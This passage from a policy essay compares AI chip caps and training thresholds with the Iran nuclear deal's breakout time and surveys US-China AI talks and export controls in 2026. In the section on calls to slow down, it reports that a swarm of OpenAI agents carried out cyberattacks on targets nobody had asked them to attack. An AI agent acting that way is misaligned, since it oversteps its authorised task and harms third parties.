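| Compute-share cap of 15%, with 7% of chips idle | Moves all working chips to research | Research computing rises sixfold almost at once |
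| Stock cap of 10,000 chips, if more are available | Builds a site for 100,000 and runs it | 8 months for 10^27 FLOP |
| Stock cap of 10,000 chips, if no more are available | Runs the chips it has | 3 years for 10^27 FLOP |
| Production cap | Makes extra chips | Depends on spare factory capacity; a new factory takes 2 to 4 years |

### The Iran nuclear deal

The best-known attempt to write a breakout time into an agreement is the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), which Iran concluded with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. It dealt with centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by increasing the share of the isotope uranium-235. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 3 to 5% for power stations or to about 90% for weapons.

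*How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (Defense One, 2020), by a former US nuclear security official, explains how breakout time was calculated for Iran. It meant the time Iran would need to produce enough material for its first bomb. This depended on the amount and enrichment level of Iran's enriched uranium, and on the number and type of centrifuges available to enrich it further. Negotiators could loosen the limit on one of these factors if they tightened the limit on another. When talks began, breakout time was a matter of weeks, and the US negotiators had instructions to raise it to a year for at least a decade.

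| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 12,000 kg | 300 kg, for 15 years | Existing models that a state could train further |
| Highest enrichment | Nearly 20% | 3.67%, for 15 years | Training threshold |
| Centrifuges | 19,000 of various types | 5,060 of the oldest type enriching uranium, for 10 years | Stock cap |

The first row is easy to overlook in an AI agreement. A trained model, like enriched uranium, contains work that a state has already done. A state that starts from a large existing model may need far less new computation than one that starts from nothing, which is a good reason for the MIRI agreement's separate, lower limit on post-training.

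The deal also restricted research on better centrifuges, since faster machines would have shortened breakout time even if their number stayed the same. Inspectors would monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge parts for 20, to make it harder for Iran to supply a secret plant.

Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official at the time, later wrote that the year was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response". The April 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service's report on Iran quotes this explanation and adds that the figure helped to sell the deal politically.

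The one-year figure was an incomplete measure of danger. It covered only declared sites, although US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. It also counted only the time needed to produce the material for a single bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that building the weapon would take several more months, and that Iran was very unlikely to risk everything on one untested device. The time needed for a single training run is a better measure for AI, because a state can copy one finished model onto all its chips.

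### What happened to the one-year limit

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal. In July 2019 inspectors began finding that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring the deal required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). By March 2022, less than three years after the first confirmed breach, a US official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week.

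Returning to the old limits would no longer have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had gained experience with more advanced centrifuges. An AI agreement could have the same problem. If a state develops better training methods while outside the limits, its old chip stock becomes more dangerous even if it later returns to compliance.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iran's stockpile included about 441 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which needs relatively little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors have not been allowed back into the bombed sites, and the highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors also don't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors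 planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

The strikes seem to have added little time. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies estimated Iran needed nine months to build a weapon before the June 2025 war and a year afterwards. Further attacks in 2026 did not change the estimate. These estimates are for building a whole weapon, so they aren't comparable with the one-week estimate for its material. In a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. US and Iranian officials say Iran has not resumed enrichment, but in November the IAEA reported that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the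 undamaged Bushehr power station.

An attack on a data centre could leave other countries similarly uncertain. It would destroy chips, but the state might already have copied a partly trained model to another site, and a model is much easier to hide than uranium.

### Getting more time without a low cap

The MIRI agreement has several measures against breakout that would let countries keep large numbers of chips.

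Other countries could more easily disable chips if they were gathered in fewer, declared sites, as Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors might have to be able to reach each site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* refers more bluntly to destroying the chips. Gathering chips doesn't slow a training run, though, and may speed it up, because chips in the same building can exchange data faster. This makes the limits on links between groups of chips more important.

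The Executive Council could switch off chips remotely if inspectors couldn't verify compliance. But it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an order against its own chips. Finke describes proposals that avoid this problem by giving signatories keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could stop development by withholding its key.

The expiring licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would also work without a vote. If every licence allowed one week of work, a million chips could complete at most 6 × 10^26 FLOP after their owner expelled the inspectors, below the forbidden 10^27. For a stock as large as the American one, the licences would have to expire in less than a day. All these methods depend on locks that a government can't remove from chips in its possession. Scher and colleagues think adding such features to existing chips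 could take one to two years once engineers have developed them, if inspectors are already tracking the chips.

**Limits on production.** If a country's chip stock grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, breakout time falls about tenfold a year. A run that takes 12 days on one million chips would take 28 hours a year later on 3.3 million. If a production cap held the stock at one million, better algorithms would still cut the run to about four days.

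*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how growing computing power can also undermine a pause that both countries obey. In the model, a country six months behind the paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development on the first day. Because computing power doubles every six months during the pause, it would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 if it resumed after two. Detecting the violation ten months after it began would be soon enough if the country resumed on the first day, but too late if it resumed a year into the pause.

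In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the monitoring it needs after about 19 months. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. These figures are illustrative. In the main example, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first once the pause ends, so the result matters mainly if a temporary lead is valuable. The catch-up time shortens in this model because computing power grows, so a cap on chip production would slow the decline.

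**Destroying surplus chips.** Iran stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring, so they remained available if the deal collapsed. The MIRI agreement is stricter. Inspectors would supervise the destruction of surplus chips, and nobody could reuse the parts without permission. But destruction adds little time unless a country destroys nearly all its chips. If a country with a million chips destroyed half of them, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 23 days instead of 12. To reach one year, the Iran deal's target for breakout time, it would have to destroy about 97% of them, leaving 32,000.

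Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, compared with 12 in the MIRI agreement. The shorter period is meant for a case in which a state outside the agreement has just bought enough chips to catch up. A year's notice might keep members from leaving in time to stay ahead of that state. Neither period would delay a state that expelled the inspectors.

### Was MIRI right to keep the chips?

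Dismantling the chips and the factories could lengthen the time a state needs to break out to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues still kept the chips because they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop "rogue states".

A state with few chips would break out slowly. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would need about three years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and members of the agreement would control nearly all its possible suppliers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that the state's existing chips would gradually wear out. Other countries would have time to impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware, which is roughly the order the team proposes.

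The judgement is much less convincing for the United States and China. China's two million chips could complete the same run in about six days, and a tenth of the American stock could do it in about eight. Inspectors could carry out a challenge inspection within 24 hours, but governments would then have only days to agree on a response. In Iran's case, almost six years passed between the first confirmed breach and the bombing. Attacking data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would also be far more dangerous.

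Either country would be more likely to respond by restarting its own AI development. The MIRI team expects that countries with their own hardware may join the race if they aren't sure they can stop the state that broke the agreement. Large chip stocks speed up this response as well as the breakout. If China started a forbidden run and American officials noticed within a few days, the United States could use its larger stock to finish first. China could not do the same if the United States broke out. The threat might deter China from cheating, but carrying it out would restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

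The judgement also depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. If it needs 10^29 FLOP, a million chips would take about three years, so governments could leave the chips in place and still have plenty of time to respond. If it needs only 10^25 FLOP, the same chips would take less than three hours.

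## Which limits could the United States and China accept?

The United States and China would each ask how a limit would affect its strength relative to the other. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.5 million H100-equivalents and China about two million, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects a similar ratio for 2027 unless US controls become stricter. The projection compares chips installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

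### What each rule does to a 7-to-1 lead

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap of 2 million | Gives up 12.5 million chips (86%) | Keeps all its chips | 1 to 1 |
| Equal cap of 14.5 million | Keeps its chips but can't add any | May grow sevenfold | 1 to 1, once China fills its cap |
| Freeze on both stocks | Keeps its chips | Keeps its chips | 7 to 1 |
| Both halve their stocks | 7.25 million | 1 million | 7 to 1 |
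| The 5:3 ratio of 1922, at the American level | 14.5 million | Up to 8.7 million | 5 to 3 |
| Common training threshold | Same largest run as China | Same largest run as the United States | 7 to 1 in chips |

An equal cap on chip stocks set at China's level would require the United States to scrap most of its industry's chips. If the cap were set at the American level, neither country would have to scrap any, but the United States could not add to its stock while China caught up. That would take just under three years if China's stock doubled every year.

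A freeze would spare the United States this but keep China in second place. In 1922 Japan accepted 60% of the American battleship tonnage in return for a ban on new Pacific bases, but twelve years later it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A freeze on chips would give China about 14%. Unequal limits can work if the side with the lower limit has an advantage elsewhere. In 1972 the United States accepted fewer missile silos than the Soviet Union while it was putting more warheads on each missile. It isn't obvious what comparable advantage China would have.

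A training threshold avoids the argument about ratios because one number applies to both countries. China already has enough chips to reach any of the proposed thresholds. The United States would lose its advantage in training larger models but could still run about seven times as many copies of a same-sized model as China, so both governments would have reasons to object.

The United States and China would also have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Most of the chips are in the United States, so most of the inspections would be too. The country with the better training methods has more to lose from a leak. China would have to open sites that outsiders know very little about.

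### The call to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allowed. The plan would not cap chips or halt training. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated strategy could provide that time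 without the United States losing its lead.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, also called for slower development (Goldstein and Salib 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). President Trump rejected the idea almost immediately, saying that America had to stay ahead of China. Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

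In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The United States would then be asking China to cooperate while deliberately restricting China's access to chips.

Some American writers dispute Trump's reasoning. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misjudge China's capabilities. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

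Whether it is depends on how a government ranks the outcomes. Suppose it gives 10 points to mutual restraint, 6 to racing alone, 3 to a race between both countries and 0 to restraint while its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, restraint is the better choice when

10*p* > 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 43%. Inspections could raise a government's confidence past that point. But if the government gives 12 points to racing alone, because it thinks winning is worth the danger, racing scores higher at every value of *p*. Verification can't help with that disagreement, and Trump's public remarks suggest that he is closer to the second ranking.

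### What the two governments have agreed

The 2026 talks had a modest precedent. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*).

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing and signed nothing, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

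In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one says "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one says "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

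The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

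China's version is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

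None of these commitments limits chips, training or AI research. In their statements on the talks, neither government took a position on whether an agreement should restrict chip stocks or chip use. The rule on military decisions restricts a use of AI, but inspectors couldn't check it by counting chips or measuring their power, because the rule concerns who gives an order.

The two governments' other policies are better evidence of what they want. The United States already limits China's chip stock through export controls and accepts no limit on its own. China objects to those controls, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists them among the disputes that the November meeting left unsettled.

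### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Xi has sounded more willing than Trump to set boundaries. At the White House in September, he said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had just written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. China's foreign ministry later called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

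Xi's words are closer to a use limit than to a chip cap, since they concern what AI does rather than how much hardware a country owns. But they could cover anything from a rule on military orders to a ban on superintelligence. They also don't amount to accepting a slowdown. According to Al Jazeera's report on the September summit, reposted as *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), both presidents rebuffed American technology companies' calls to slow development.

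Xi also appeared to complain about export controls during the September talks. He told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). A government that holds this view would find it hard to sign a treaty that wrote its chip disadvantage into law.

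Xi has also offered developing economies an alternative to American AI. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, the same weekend Trump rejected a slowdown, Xi proposed a China-led network of open-source AI for them. China could still accept a training threshold if the models it shared stayed below that threshold. It would have more trouble with a rule on which models may run, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

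Chinese scholars also question who would write the rules. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, criticises how the United States handled Anthropic's Mythos model. Dong writes that models are judged dangerous mainly by standards that American institutions wrote for American companies, and that outsiders learn little about who assessed them. The same complaint would apply to a use limit if American experts decided which training methods were safe. Counting chips requires less judgement, though the two countries would still have to agree on how to rate each other's chips.

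Arms control itself may have a worse reputation in Beijing than in Washington. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing in which an American columnist told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but it shows how a weaker rival might associate an arms control treaty with the side that eventually lost.

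### Could chip supplies buy an agreement?

Goldstein and Salib predict that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If they are right, China would reject a freeze on chip stocks, and probably also the slowdown Amodei hopes for, in which the United States keeps its lead. Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to cut off China's chips and throttle its AI development, so that China would be better off with a mutual deal than without one.

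The strength of this threat depends on how well China could do without American chips. Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of American to Chinese computing power under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms rent American computing power through the large US cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States stops smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China is currently allowed to buy.

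| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If China refused a deal, it would still trail the United States in computing power in all four outcomes for 2030. But a freeze at 7 to 1 would leave China better off in only one of them, in which the United States enforces strict controls and China's own chip industry falls short of expectations. China would have good reason to accept a freeze only if it expected that outcome.

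The two governments seem to disagree about how likely China's chip industry is to catch up. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is building up its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". If Chinese leaders are more optimistic, they will see the American threat as weaker than the Americans do and hold out for better terms.

Because there have been few orders, withdrawing the H200 licences alone would also put little pressure on China. Most of the pressure would have to come from stopping smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes an earlier version of this problem, when the Trump administration let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20. The policy was supposed to keep China reliant on American technology, but China was already trying to become self-reliant.

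The United States has also begun to carry out the threat without asking for a deal in return. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in other countries. On 23 November it restricted exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing chips, and six other companies in Southeast Asia. American negotiators could offer to relax these measures, but that would divide their own side. Rhodium describes a camp, including Anthropic, that thinks the United States can risk slowing down only if controls slow China too.

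Rhodium expects neither policy to prevail completely. Fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who influences Trump will probably keep the United States from committing to either. China may then doubt that the United States would carry out a threat to cut supplies or keep a promise to restore them.

If the United States sold China chips in exchange for restraint, it would probably prefer a limit on use. The chips would add to China's stock until they wore out, so the United States would want to know how China was using them. China might accept monitoring more readily for chips it couldn't otherwise get than for chips it already has.

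### Would a count be easier to accept?

Supporters of a chip cap can argue that it is less intrusive than a limit on use, because inspectors only have to count chips. Nuclear arms control also began with simple counts. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers that satellites could see, and they accepted detailed inspections only in later treaties.

Satellites can't count chips, so inspectors would have to enter data centres and follow production inside Chinese factories. This would show the United States how well China's chip industry was doing. A full declaration would also reveal how many smuggled chips China has, and perhaps help American officials find the suppliers. In a war, either country could use the other's list of sites to choose targets.

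A loose cap, meant only to keep the two countries' chip stocks in rough proportion, would need less of this access than a cap low enough to stop dangerous training.

The numbers would be the harder part of a chip cap to negotiate. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, delegates argued over individual battleships even though everyone could see them. A chip cap would force the United States and China to put in writing how much weaker one of them should be, or how many chips the stronger should give up. With a training threshold, they would argue about inspectors instead. That might be easier to settle because better equipment can make inspections less intrusive, but it can't close the gap between 14% and parity.

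### Where cooperation looks realistic

Researchers from both countries have mostly looked for smaller steps. Shih and eleven colleagues, who include Chinese and Western scholars, draw on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could verify each other's commitments on AI. They compare methods and discuss how to conduct verification research that both sides would trust. They present this as preparation for more capable systems, which may need more ambitious agreements.

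An earlier paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), reached a similar conclusion by weighing several fields of safety research against four risks of working with a rival. It found that verification mechanisms and shared protocols might suit cooperation particularly well.

The two governments could start work on verification before deciding whether to limit chips or their use, because either limit would need inspectors and equipment that both sides trust. That work would not settle whether they want a limit at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important decisions to be made within each country, guided by national and political self-interest. It still sees value in talks, which could make AI systems in both countries safer and show each government what precautions the other takes.
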